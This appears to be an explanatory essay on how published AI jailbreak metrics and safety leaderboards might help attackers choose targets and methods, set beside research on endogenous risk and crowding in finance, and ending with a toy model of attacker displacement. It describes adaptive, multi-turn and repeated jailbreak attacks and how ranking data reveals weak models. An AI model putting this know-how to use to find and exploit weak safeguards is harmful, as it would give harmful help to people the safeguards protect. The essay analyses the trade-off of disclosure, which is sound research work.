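# How Published AI Safety Metrics Change What Attackers Do

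## What does a published safety metric tell an attacker?

An AI safety metric is a figure that summarises how an AI system behaved when someone tested it for misuse. Companies that build large language models, the technology behind chatbots and AI agents, release such figures with most major models, and outside organisations release their own. Many of the figures concern safeguards, which are measures that stop an AI system from giving harmful help, such as refusal training, input and output filters, or account monitoring. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked.

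People who want harmful help can read the figures too. Someone who learns that a certain kind of trick works far more often on one chatbot than on its rivals can use it there. Once attackers do this, the testers' average understates how often real attacks succeed, even if it was correct when they computed it. Publication also helps prevent attacks, because developers repair the weaknesses that testers expose and buyers can choose the safer product. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between figures.

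### From a test to a number

Every test rests on a threat model, which *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines as the assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. The testers then collect harmful requests, turn them into attacks, send the attacks to the system and grade its responses. Attacks can be static, meaning the tester fixes them in advance, or adaptive, meaning a person or program reads each response and revises the next attempt.

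A published jailbreak rate depends heavily on how the answers are graded. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. One program scored the answers during the attacks. Five other AI models then regraded every apparent success, and Franco counted a jailbreak only where at least four of the five found real harm. For one adaptive attack on the model Opus 4.8, 15.5% of the apparent successes met that standard, so the first program's scores alone would have produced a rate more than six times as high.

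The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful result, for a stated set of attacks and a stated system. The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. Suppose a tester has 50 harmful requests and tries four attacks on each, for 200 attempts. The model declines 180 and answers 20. Of those 20 answers, 12 are vague or harmless and 8 give real help. The refusal rate is 180/200, or 90%, and the attack success rate is 8/200, or 4%. The two do not add up to 100% because some answers are useless to the attacker. Counting by request instead of by attempt can give a higher success rate. If the 8 successes fall on 8 different requests, an attacker who tries all four attacks on each request gets help with 8 of the 50, or 16%.

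A high refusal rate does not by itself show that a model is hard to break. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with compliance on harmless ones. In Franco's data, Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of attempts under an adaptive attack that explores many rewordings and keeps the promising ones, while the newer Fable 5 replied to only 56%. Fable 5 had a much better headline score, mostly because it replied less often. Among the prompts that each model answered, the attack succeeded at nearly the same rate, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5.

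Cost to break is the estimated money or effort an attacker needs to find a working attack on a system. The research nonprofit FAR.AI publishes estimates in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. For models on which they found none, they give a statistical lower bound. The estimates assume that the attacker uses FAR.AI's toolkit, so someone with better tools or a tip from a forum may pay much less.

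A leaderboard, finally, is a public ranking of systems by their scores on a common test.

### Who publishes, and what they reveal

At the end of 2026, developers still publish some of the most detailed figures about their own models, mostly in system cards, the documents that accompany a release and describe its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal rates for static jailbreaks in three harm areas (biological, violence and cybersecurity). It also plots how well the model resists adaptive attackers as the number of attempts grows, giving credit only if the model avoids unsafe help in every attempt. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers used in production, so the results cover only one layer of protection.

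Developers like to show how much a new model improves on its predecessor, but the comparison also reveals the predecessor's weakness. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is useful to an attacker as long as the older model stays on sale, though less useful than it looks. OpenAI cautions in the system card that it built its static attacks to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on them, and that the scores do not describe ordinary traffic.

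Developers also describe weak areas in words. When Anthropic introduced its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it called its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult to break. In the same summary, it reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm and room for improvement in parts of child safety. Readers can learn from this where protection is weaker, even though the summary gives no attack success rate.

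Independent evaluators compare models from different companies under the same conditions, which developers rarely do. Besides FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis, they include the security firm Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the hardest and easiest models to break in its latest public contest. Arena, a company that began as a Berkeley research project, released a ranking of 15 downloadable models in December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times on every model in an isolated environment with no network. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with a range from 3.6% to 44.2%. They complied more often with requests involving scams (18.9%) than with those involving cyberattacks (11.6%).

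Industry consortia tend to be more guarded. MLCommons, which builds shared benchmarks, removed system names from the results of its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, modelled on the one that computer security uses for software flaws. The rating covers the capability a jailbreak unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Defenders need such a ranking to decide what to repair first, but publishing the rating of each jailbreak would give attackers the same ranking.

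Government institutes make up the remaining group. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests leading models and publishes selected findings, typically whether its experts got past a safeguard and how much effort they needed. It does not publish the working jailbreaks.

### Three uses for an attacker

The simplest use of a published safety metric is to choose a target. An attacker who doesn't mind which model they use can start at the bottom of a leaderboard, and Timm and colleagues warn that people whom one model refuses could "shop around". Most attackers want one particular thing, so a breakdown by kind of harm is more useful to them than an overall rank. Franco found that the models' weak points barely overlapped. Opus 4.8 gave in to technical requests more often than Fable 5, which hardly ever did but was the worst of the three on misinformation.

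Published figures also help an attacker choose a method. Franco's static attacks succeeded in 0.2% of attempts or fewer, and the strongest adaptive attack in 5% to 9%, depending on the model. Suppose three of the four attacks in the invented test were static and together produced 2 successes in 150 attempts, while the one adaptive attack produced 6 in 50. The success rates are 1.3% and 12%, or 4% overall. If real attackers had been using the same mix and now all switch to the adaptive attack, their success rate triples to 12%, even though the model hasn't changed. The separate rates are still accurate, but the 4% average no longer describes how often real attacks succeed.

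An attacker needs more than one score to choose well among methods, because a model's performance against one class of attack is a poor guide to its performance against another. The technology company Cisco (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks that run over several turns and found gaps of up to 55 percentage points between their success rates. Which type succeeded more often depended on the model. Publishing only the single-message rate therefore misleads attackers as well as other readers.

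The remaining use is to learn from the system's own replies whether an attempt is getting closer to success. In one of the attacks that Franco ran, a program reads the model's last refusal and uses it to rewrite the request. Such an attacker can use published figures mainly to predict whether persistence will work, for example from OpenAI's curve of success by number of attempts.

Repeating a request can succeed even when the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. In Arena's test, the share of requests that a model carried out rose from 15% to 28.8% when the testers counted a success in any of five runs. The runs included no follow-up questions, so the rise came from chance variation between identical attempts. For the most compliant model, the share rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. It would have reached about 95% if every request had the same 44.2% chance of success in each run, so the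 model must comply with some requests far more readily than others. An attacker therefore gains more by finding those requests than by repeating one that keeps failing.

How much a published metric helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could have found out alone. Anyone with an account can discover in an afternoon that an old jailbreak no longer works. But comparing dozens of models across many kinds of harm, and grading the answers properly, takes money and skill, so published results of that kind save an attacker real effort.

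### Why this differs from gaming the score

Most writing about how metrics fail concerns the party being measured. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The usual example is a school that teaches to the exam. An AI developer could do the same by training a model on the attacks used in the test.

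Testers guard against this danger. OpenAI took half of the prompts in each static evaluation from an attacking program that it had not used to generate training data, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. These precautions keep the developer from distorting the score. Unlike the developer, an attacker isn't being scored and has no reason to want the number higher or lower, and the precautions don't stop an attacker from reading an accurate score and acting on it.

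Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a metric diverges from the goal behind it. In the regressional kind, whoever picks the highest score partly selects for luck. In the extremal kind, the pursuit of high scores leads to unfamiliar conditions where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, the regulator (whoever relies on the metric) breaks the relationship by intervening. In adversarial Goodhart, the category that covers attackers, another agent with different goals breaks it.

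In their basic model of the adversarial case, the regulator cares about a goal G_R but sees only the metric M_R = G_R + X, where X is error. The agent has a goal G_A and knows which metric the regulator uses, so it favours situations in which M_A = G_A · X is high. When the regulator later selects for a high M_R, it selects for large errors as well as real quality, and because of the agent's earlier choices, those errors now serve the agent.

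For safeguards, M_R is a model's published resistance to attack, G_R is its resistance to the people who will actually attack it, and X is the amount by which the score overstates G_R. The attacker looks for a large X. The match is inexact because Manheim and Garrabrant's agent influences what the regulator selects, whereas an attacker can leave the ranking unchanged and exploit the error after buyers and developers have relied on it. They use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the regulator's own reward creates the bad behaviour, as in the story, perhaps a legend, of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so led people to breed them. Attacks on safeguards don't fit that term, because attackers had their motives before anyone published a leaderboard.

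El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large gaps occur. In their weak form of Goodhart's law, further optimisation is merely useless, while in the strong form, which long tails favour, it does harm. The theorem covers someone who optimises the measure, whereas an attacker searches for the discrepancy directly. It still suggests that such a search does most damage where there are very large gaps, so a safeguard that works well on average but has a few of them is a greater concern than its average implies.

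### The same figures in defenders' hands

Owotogbe and colleagues point out that evidence of robustness can go out of date after deployment, when the data, the model or the conditions of use change. If a developer repairs a weakness, for example, the published figure then understates the model's robustness. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure that its new models resist them. Anthropic reports that updating the instructions its chat service gives the model largely dealt with the problems it had found with self-harm and child safety. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack for which a defence already exists, and that governments could make a minimum standard a condition of public purchasing. Artificial Analysis wants its index to help users choose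 a model, and MLCommons says in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* that its benchmarks are partly meant to inform purchasers.

Most of these are statements of purpose, and they do not show how many developers repaired something, or how many buyers switched, because of a published figure. An attacker can use a new ranking on the day it appears, while a repair takes time and, for downloadable models like the ones Arena tested, never reaches the copies people already have. However, FAR.AI expects attackers who are refused by one model to try several others whether or not anyone publishes a ranking. If so, a ranking only shortens their search. Settling the question would require counts of real attempts, before and after publication, against the systems that scored well and the systems that scored badly. Success rates, refusal rates and costs are not enough, because they all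 describe systems under test.

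## How did risk measures in finance change the risk they measured?

Finance has a much longer record than AI of people acting on measurements of risk. Banks and investment funds estimate daily how much they could lose, and they buy or sell when the estimates change. Their trades move prices, and the next day's estimates depend on those prices. Economists have worked out how this loop can make the estimates misleading. Researchers can compare that theory with data from several market crises, especially the one in August 2007.

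### Risk from inside the system

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) distinguishes endogenous risk from exogenous risk, which comes from outside a system, as an earthquake does. Endogenous risk arises inside the system when people's reactions to events create new shocks or amplify old ones.

Danielsson and Shin open with the example of London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames. Within moments of its opening on 10 June 2000, it swayed so violently that some walkers clung to the rails, and it was then closed for more than 18 months. Walkers push slightly sideways, left and then right, about once a second, and the bridge swayed most readily at that frequency. If a thousand people walk independently, their pushes mostly cancel, and the chance that they all step together is close to zero. Danielsson and Shin presume that the engineers reasoned this way. But when a gust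 of wind moves the bridge, everyone shifts their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. This pushes the bridge further, so people shift again. Danielsson and Shin argue that with enough people on the bridge, the chance that they end up in step is close to one.

In tests after the closure, the bridge's sway grew only slightly as the crowd rose to 156 people, then sharply when ten more joined. An engineer who had tested it with 100 walkers would have correctly measured a small sway, but that measurement would not have helped predict what would happen with 200.

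Endogenous risk appears wherever people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. Danielsson and Shin compare roulette with poker. A roulette player can estimate the odds from past spins, because nobody's bets affect the wheel. In poker, the outcome depends on what the other players do, and they may do something new. Risk models in finance mostly treat the market as a roulette wheel. That works well enough while traders hold varied positions and their trades roughly offset each other, but it fails when many follow the same strategy.

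Before the stock market crash of October 1987, many funds used portfolio insurance, a method that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. Formal programmes of this kind covered about $100 billion, roughly 3% of the market's value. In the three trading days before Monday 19 October, the market fell by about 10%. The programmes' rules required about $12 billion of sales over those days, but the funds had made only about $4 billion, so much of the selling was still to come when the market opened on Monday. A small fund could have followed the rule alone without trouble, but so many funds followed it together that their sales overwhelmed the market.

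### A risk limit that forces sales

Most of this literature concerns one measure, Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred, or about 2.5 days a year. VaR does not measure how far losses exceed $10 million on those days.

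The simplest way to calculate it assumes that daily returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average near zero. On 1% of days, the loss then exceeds 2.33 standard deviations. Traders call the standard deviation of returns volatility, so

VaR = 2.33 × daily volatility × size of position.

Suppose a fund has $10 million of capital and a rule that its VaR may not exceed its capital. The largest position it can hold is $10 million / (2.33 × volatility), which is about $215 million at a volatility of 2% and about $143 million at 3%. If the fund is at its limit when measured volatility rises from 2% to 3%, it must sell about $72 million, a third of its holdings, even if nobody has changed their mind about what the assets are worth.

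One small fund could do this without affecting the market, but if many funds are at the same limit, their sales push the price down and make it more volatile. If volatility rises to 4%, the limit falls to 107, which forces more sales. Falling prices also reduce capital. If the price drops by 1% before the fund has sold anything, its position of 215 loses about 2.1, leaving capital of 7.9. The limit at 3% volatility is then 112 instead of 143. The fund must now sell about 100, and the next volatility estimate will include the price moves that these sales caused.

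The feedback also works in reverse when markets are calm. If volatility falls to 1%, the same capital of 10 supports a position of 429, so funds can buy more. Their purchases hold prices up and keep the market calm for a while.

Regulators have at times relaxed their rules to stop the selling. Britain required life insurers to show that they would remain solvent if the market fell by a further 25%. The authorities suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and weakened it in the summer of 2002, as share prices fell again. Danielsson and Shin explain the second change as an attempt to keep insurers from being forced to sell shares.

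### Perceived and actual risk

The arithmetic above does not determine how volatile the market will be once everyone has reacted. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) treats this volatility as a fixed point, a value that a function returns unchanged. The function takes the volatility that traders expect and returns the volatility that their trading produces. The market is in equilibrium when the two are equal.

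As an invented example, suppose news alone would give the market a daily volatility of 1%, and trading adds half of whatever volatility traders expect. If they expect 3%, actual volatility is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5%. If they then expect 2.5%, it is 2.25%, and so on down to 2%, where expected and actual volatility are equal. Half of that 2% comes from news and half from traders' reactions. If trading added 0.8 of the expected volatility instead of 0.5, volatility would settle at 5% with the same news.

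In the full model, the traders are financial institutions that care only about expected profit and face one restriction, that VaR may not exceed their capital V. Other investors buy more when the price falls, and random shocks shift their demand. Because the institutions have no dislike of risk, any caution they show must come from the limit. The actual volatility σ depends on the expected volatility σ̃:

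σ = ησ_z + V(σ̃ + V ∂σ̃/∂V)

The first term is the volatility that the outside shocks would cause on their own. The second reflects changes in the institutions' wealth, and the third reflects changes in what they expect as their capital changes. Setting σ equal to σ̃ and solving gives

σ(V) = ησ_z · x e^(−x) Ei(x), with x = α²δ/V,

where α measures how tight the limit is, δ is the size of the group of other investors, and Ei is a standard function called the exponential integral.

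Danielsson and colleagues set the volatility from outside shocks at 40% a year. With the limit and the outside shocks held fixed, the formula gives a total volatility of about 11% when the institutions' capital is 20, 37% when it is 10, and 58% when it is 5. As capital approaches zero, the institutions drop out of the market and volatility returns to 40%. Institutions with plenty of capital can buy when others sell, so they absorb shocks and make the market calmer than it would be without them. When their capital runs low, a fall in price forces them to sell, which makes the market more volatile.

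Traders in this equilibrium expect the correct volatility, but volatility describes the usual size of price moves, and it can fall while the danger of a rare, very large loss grows. In the model, the ratio of an institution's assets to its capital is 1 divided by VaR per dollar of assets. If measured risk halves, the institution can double its holdings with the same capital. The extra buying dampens volatility, so measured risk falls again. Meanwhile, the risk of a crash rises because institutions are accumulating positions that they will have to sell if their capital shrinks. Measured volatility jumps after a crash begins, perhaps when much of the forced selling is already over.

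Danielsson and colleagues conclude that models which treat risk as exogenous underestimate it in calm periods and overestimate it in a crisis. They guess that the roulette view does little harm on 99.9% of trading days, but the remaining 0.1% are the days that matter for financial stability. A forecaster who checked such a model against ordinary days would find little wrong with it. (Computer scientists study forecasts that change their own targets under the name performative prediction, which the next section takes up.)

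The model shows that a risk limit alone can produce long calm periods and sudden crashes, because its designers switched off every other cause. They calibrated its parameters roughly and had not yet estimated them from data, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of a real market's volatility comes from risk limits.

### When a regulator adopts the measure

Banks first used VaR for their own purposes, and regulators then built it into their rules. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) argues that this step made the measure less reliable and proposes a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

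He reasons that a risk forecast that restricts what banks may hold changes their trades and therefore the risk, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. If every bank followed its own strategy, the effects of their trades would partly cancel out. A uniform rule makes banks act alike, especially in a crisis, when it restricts them most.

His main example is the crisis that followed Russia's default in August 1998. Most financial institutions then used similar models, built on several years of calm data, and regulation gave many of them similar limits. When the crisis came, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40, which broke many of the limits. Under the VaR formula above, a rise of that size cuts the permitted position by 60%. The institutions all sold volatile assets and bought safe ones at about the same time, which made prices fall further and buyers harder to find.

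"Breaks down" is a strong phrase for the evidence Daníelsson had. He acknowledges that regulation played no direct part in the crash of 1987, which a shared trading method was enough to cause. The models also forecast badly for ordinary statistical reasons. Daníelsson tested several of them on data from the 1990s and divided the number of times the actual loss exceeded the forecast VaR by the expected number. A perfect model would score 1. One of the most widely used types scored from 0.37 to 2.18, depending on the asset and the length of data behind the forecast. So when a model fails in a crisis, part of the failure may have nothing to do with how people reacted to it.

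No one can count the crises that financial regulation has prevented. Daníelsson notes that if the rules work, the only proof is an absence of crises. It is similarly hard to tell whether publishing jailbreak rates does more good than harm, because the attacks that a fix prevents leave no record.

A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. In a VoxEU column, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand argue that a step that makes one institution safer can make others less safe, as when a bank sells risky assets in a falling market. A regulator who checks each bank separately may therefore find them all prudent even though the system is unstable.

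### Four days in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the world's most successful "quant" hedge funds, which choose investments with statistical models, suddenly lost large amounts of money. Many were market-neutral. For every dollar of shares they owned, they had sold short a dollar of other shares, meaning they had borrowed and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less. A general rise or fall in the market should barely affect such a fund. Press reports put the losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If prices followed the bell curve in the bank's models, not one such move should occur in the lifetime of the universe.

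The funds kept their positions secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general type and looked at how it would have done. Each day the strategy buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The weight of stock i among N stocks is

ω_i = −(R_i − R_m) / N,

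where R_i is the stock's return on the previous day and R_m is the average return of all the stocks. If the average stock rose by 1%, a stock that rose by 3% gets a short position and one that fell by 1% gets a long position of the same size. The strategy earns money when prices bounce back after a move. It loses money when they keep going in the same direction, as they do when someone is selling a large portfolio over several days. That makes it a useful detector of forced sales.

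The strategy had become much less profitable over the years. Its average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo suggest that funds made up for such declines with borrowed money. To match the return of 1998, a fund in 2006 would have needed positions worth nearly eight times its capital. They therefore calculated returns both without extra borrowing and with this 8:1 leverage:

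| Date in 2007 | Simulated strategy | With 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The strategy's daily standard deviation in 2006 was 0.52%, so a loss of 6.85% in three days was far outside its normal range. Yet the loss over the whole week was only 0.43%. A fund with 8:1 leverage that kept its positions would have recovered most of its losses on Friday, but one that cut its positions on Wednesday or Thursday, as its own risk limits or its lenders may have required, took the losses and missed much of the recovery.

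Under Khandani and Lo's "unwind hypothesis", one or more large market-neutral funds had to close positions quickly, possibly to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Selling the shares they owned pushed those prices down, and buying back the shares they had sold short pushed those prices up. Every fund with a similar portfolio lost money on both sides. Many reduced their positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further against the rest. By Friday the selling had ended and prices rebounded.

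Several details fit this account. The S&P 500 rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so bad news about the economy can't easily explain the losses on those days. The strategy did worst among mid-sized companies, where quant funds were most likely to trade because the largest stocks offered too little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk. The quick recovery suggests temporary pressure on prices, since a lasting change in the companies' value would have kept prices at their new levels. In August 1998, when the bond markets were in turmoil but quant equity funds were fewer and smaller, the same strategy had shown little sign of stress.

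### What the record of trades added

Daily prices can't show when during a day the selling began. In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used about 805 million individual trades in 1,500 American stocks between July and September 2007. They also built portfolios from five factors, measurable traits that investors use to pick stocks, such as a low price relative to the company's assets or a strong recent rise in price.

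The trouble started before the losses. Portfolios of stocks that looked cheap relative to assets, earnings or cash flow had been drifting down since the beginning of July. For each day, Khandani and Lo measured how much of the difference in trading between stocks the five factors could explain. In normal conditions, the figure should have stayed about the same. It never reached 5% before July, but rose above 10% in early August. Large trades had also become harder to make. By their estimate, a trade worth $5,000 on 26 July moved a stock's price as much as one worth about $353,000 had on 2 July.

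Khandani and Lo then looked for the hours in which prices kept moving in one direction. They found a short wave of apparent selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. The worst losses came only on 8 August, when they think market-makers pulled back. Market-makers are firms that buy when others want to sell and sell when others want to buy, for a small profit on each trade. Some were hedge funds with no duty to keep trading, and two days of losses gave them a reason to stop. Anyone who took their place stood to earn a large return, since the simulated strategy earned 8.20% in five days on positions opened on 8 August and 8.96% on those opened on 9 August.

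Khandani and Lo have data on the prices, the trades and the timing of the simulated losses. From these they infer, with good evidence, that one or more funds were unwinding their portfolios, but they can only guess why. They can't tell a forced sale by a fund with mortgage losses from a decision by several cautious managers to borrow less, each unaware of how many others held the same stocks. They had no access to any fund's positions or borrowing, and they describe their conclusions in both studies as tentative. In 2007 they wrote that some insiders already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even the people involved may not have seen the wider situation.

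The episode is also stronger evidence about shared strategies than about published risk measures. No regulator or newspaper had released a figure that set off the selling. Private risk limits and lenders' demands probably made the selling worse, and the funds' risk estimates failed because they did not account for what other funds would do.

### One risk model, many funds

Crowding means that many actors hold the same position. Quant funds can end up crowded without copying each other, because they find the same patterns in the same historical data. Another cause, according to Khandani and Lo, is that many funds bought their risk models from the same few suppliers, including MSCI/BARRA, Northfield and APT.

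A shared risk model can lead funds to buy the same stocks even when they make their own forecasts of returns. A typical fund uses a program that maximizes expected return minus a penalty for measured risk. In the simplest case, where the stocks' returns are unrelated, the program weights each stock in proportion to its expected return divided by its variance, which is the square of its volatility. Suppose two stocks both have an expected return of 4% and a true volatility of 30%, but the risk model omits a source of risk that affects only the first, and so puts that stock's volatility at 20%. The program then buys 1 unit of the first stock (0.04/0.04) for every 0.44 units of the second (0.04/0.09), when it should have bought equal amounts.

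Ten funds using different models would probably make different mistakes, but if all ten use the same model, they will all hold too much of the same stock and suffer losses on the same day from the risk the model omits. None of them can find the problem in its own risk report, and even a complete list of economic risks would leave out the presence of the other nine funds. Rothman, an analyst whose August 2007 reports Khandani and Lo quote, made this point about the real models, saying that they understated risk because nobody had calibrated them for "quant managers/models becoming our own asset class".

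MSCI, which sells risk models, discussed the worry about shared models in a paper written after the events. It noted that popular opinion mostly blamed similar return forecasts, made worse by borrowing and risk limits. It treated the shared risk model as a separate concern, since quant managers usually make their own forecasts but often buy the risk model.

*Portfolio construction and crowding* (Bruno, Chincarini and Ohara, 2018) provides some direct evidence for this concern. The study used fund industry data to examine how managers' portfolio construction leads to crowding. It found that crowding could be lower if managers spread themselves more evenly across different risk models, and that small changes to the risk management process would also reduce it. This supports the claim that a shared model leads to similar holdings, but other evidence is needed to link similar holdings to the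 losses of August 2007. The best available evidence for that week is still Khandani and Lo's simulation.

Researchers disagree about whether crowding makes crashes more likely in general. In *Crowded Spaces and Anomalies*, Chincarini, Lazo-Paz and Moneta (2023) found that the profits from buying stocks based on a set of well-known return patterns came mainly from the most crowded stocks. They attribute this to investors in those stocks taking on more risk of a crash and of being unable to sell, and their findings are consistent with that explanation. In *Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns*, Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke (2020) studied momentum, the strategy of buying stocks that have recently risen. They measured crowding using the holdings of large investors and generally found that more crowding went with a lower expected risk of a crash.

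Barroso and colleagues offer an explanation that may help reconcile the two results. In their model, crowding causes crashes if traders ignore their effect on each other, but if traders account for it, they hold back in time and the extra danger disappears. Khandani and Lo list, among the likely causes of the 2007 losses, a general lack of awareness of how crowded these strategies were. On this view, a published measure of crowding could have made the market safer, because a fund that knew how many others held its stocks would have had a reason to hold fewer of them.

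### What happens to a published opportunity

The examples so far concern risk measures. There is also evidence on what happens when researchers publish a way to make money in financial markets. Traders who read such research are in a position closer to that of an attacker who reads about a weak spot.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 company characteristics that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the years the original researchers had studied, profits from trading on these characteristics were 26% lower between the end of those years and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

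The middle period helps separate the effect of luck from the effect of publication. Some of the published patterns were partly luck, so profits would have fallen even if nobody had read the papers. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop in that period as the most that luck could explain, and attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. After publication, a strategy's returns also moved more closely with those of other published strategies, as one would expect if the same investors were now using all of them.

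Publication weakened these patterns but did not remove them. Chincarini and colleagues also found that the link between crowding and profits remained significant after the publication dates. Khandani and Lo simulated a strategy that had been in the academic literature since 1990, and its return fell by about nine-tenths between 1995 and 2007. They attributed the decline to several causes, including more competition, better trading technology and calmer markets, so we can't tell how much of it publication explains.

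### The common price

Investors who act on a published pattern make it less profitable because they all trade at the same market price. The first to buy an underpriced stock raises its price, leaving less profit for the next. The price also transmits losses. Danielsson and colleagues say that it both reflects what an asset is worth now and, through risk limits, forces institutions to act. In the VaR example, when another investor's sale moved the price by 1%, the fund lost about a fifth of its capital and the limit on its holdings fell.

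People who attack AI systems may not be linked in this way. A jailbreak that one person uses on a chatbot works just as well for the next person a minute later. One attacker's failure doesn't force others to give up their methods, so a chain of forced exits like that of August 2007 has no obvious counterpart among them. But attackers also have no equivalent of the price changes that discourage investors from crowding into the same trade. Any number of them could move to the weakest model on a leaderboard without making it less vulnerable.

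For attackers, the closest equivalent to a shared market price is the developer's response. When many people use the same jailbreak, the developer is more likely to notice and fix it, which takes it away from all of them at once. But a price moves with every trade, while a developer has to detect the attacks, decide to act and find a fix that works.

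## When does publishing a risk number make it wrong?

A small model shows how much a developer's delay matters. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

### Four systems and a ranking

Suppose four AI systems have attack success rates of 2%, 4%, 10% and 24%. Attackers don't know which system is weakest, so they spread their attempts evenly, and 10% of attempts succeed, the average of the four rates. A tester measures the rates correctly and publishes them along with the average.

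Some attackers who read the ranking will go straight to the weakest system. Others will doubt it, misread it or stay with a system they like. Researchers who study security games often describe such imperfect choices with a rule called quantal response, under which people choose better options more often but not always. As *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) states it, the probability of choosing option i is

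s_i = e^(λu_i) / Σ_j e^(λu_j),

where u_i is the expected payoff of option i and λ measures how closely the choice follows the payoffs. At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows they choose the best option more and more reliably. Researchers can estimate λ from behaviour, as *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (2018) did for people choosing between gates in a security game. Nobody has a good estimate for people attacking AI systems. Taking each system's success rate p as the payoff and setting λ = 10 gives:

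| Success rate p | e^(10p) | Share of attacks after publication | Contribution to overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | 7.4% | 0.15% |
| 4% | 1.49 | 9.1% | 0.36% |
| 10% | 2.72 | 16.5% | 1.65% |
| 24% | 11.02 | 67.0% | 16.08% |
| All four | 16.45 | 100% | 18.24% |

About 67% of attacks now go to the weakest system, and the overall success rate rises from 10% to about 18%, approaching 24% as λ grows. Criminologists use the term "displacement" for this kind of movement from a protected target to another. The separate rates are still correct, as in the earlier example of attackers who switch methods, but the average is not. The average has become a self-defeating measure, a published figure that becomes wrong because people act on it.

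### How quickly a repair must come

Publication also puts pressure on the developer of the weakest system to fix it. Suppose the developer cuts the success rate of attacks on that system from 24% to 5% and the tester publishes the new rate. Under the same rule, attackers now send 38% of their attacks to the system where 10% succeed and only 23% to the repaired one. The overall success rate falls to about 6%.

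Whether publication helps therefore depends on the repair lag, the time between publication of a weakness and its repair. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a week for 52 weeks, and the developer never repairs the system unless someone publishes the weakness. Without publication, 100 × 52 = 5,200 attempts succeed. With publication and a lag of L weeks, the number is

182.4 × L + 61.9 × (52 − L).

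The year's total is below 5,200 when L, the number of weeks before the repair, is less than (5,200 − 3,219)/(182.4 − 61.9), or about 16. The total is about 4,180 if the repair comes after 8 weeks and about 6,350 if it comes after 26 weeks.

The break-even point moves a good deal with λ:

| λ | Share going to the weakest system | Success before repair | Success after repair | Break-even lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
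| 5 | 46% | 14.2% | 5.7% | 26 weeks |
| 10 | 67% | 18.2% | 6.2% | 16 weeks |
| 20 | 92% | 22.6% | 7.2% | 9 weeks |
| Unlimited | 100% | 24% | 10% | none |

In the last row, every attacker always picks the weakest system. After the repair, they all move to the one that breaks 10% of the time, so they do as well as they did before publication. To make up for the earlier losses, the developers would have to fix the second-weakest system too.

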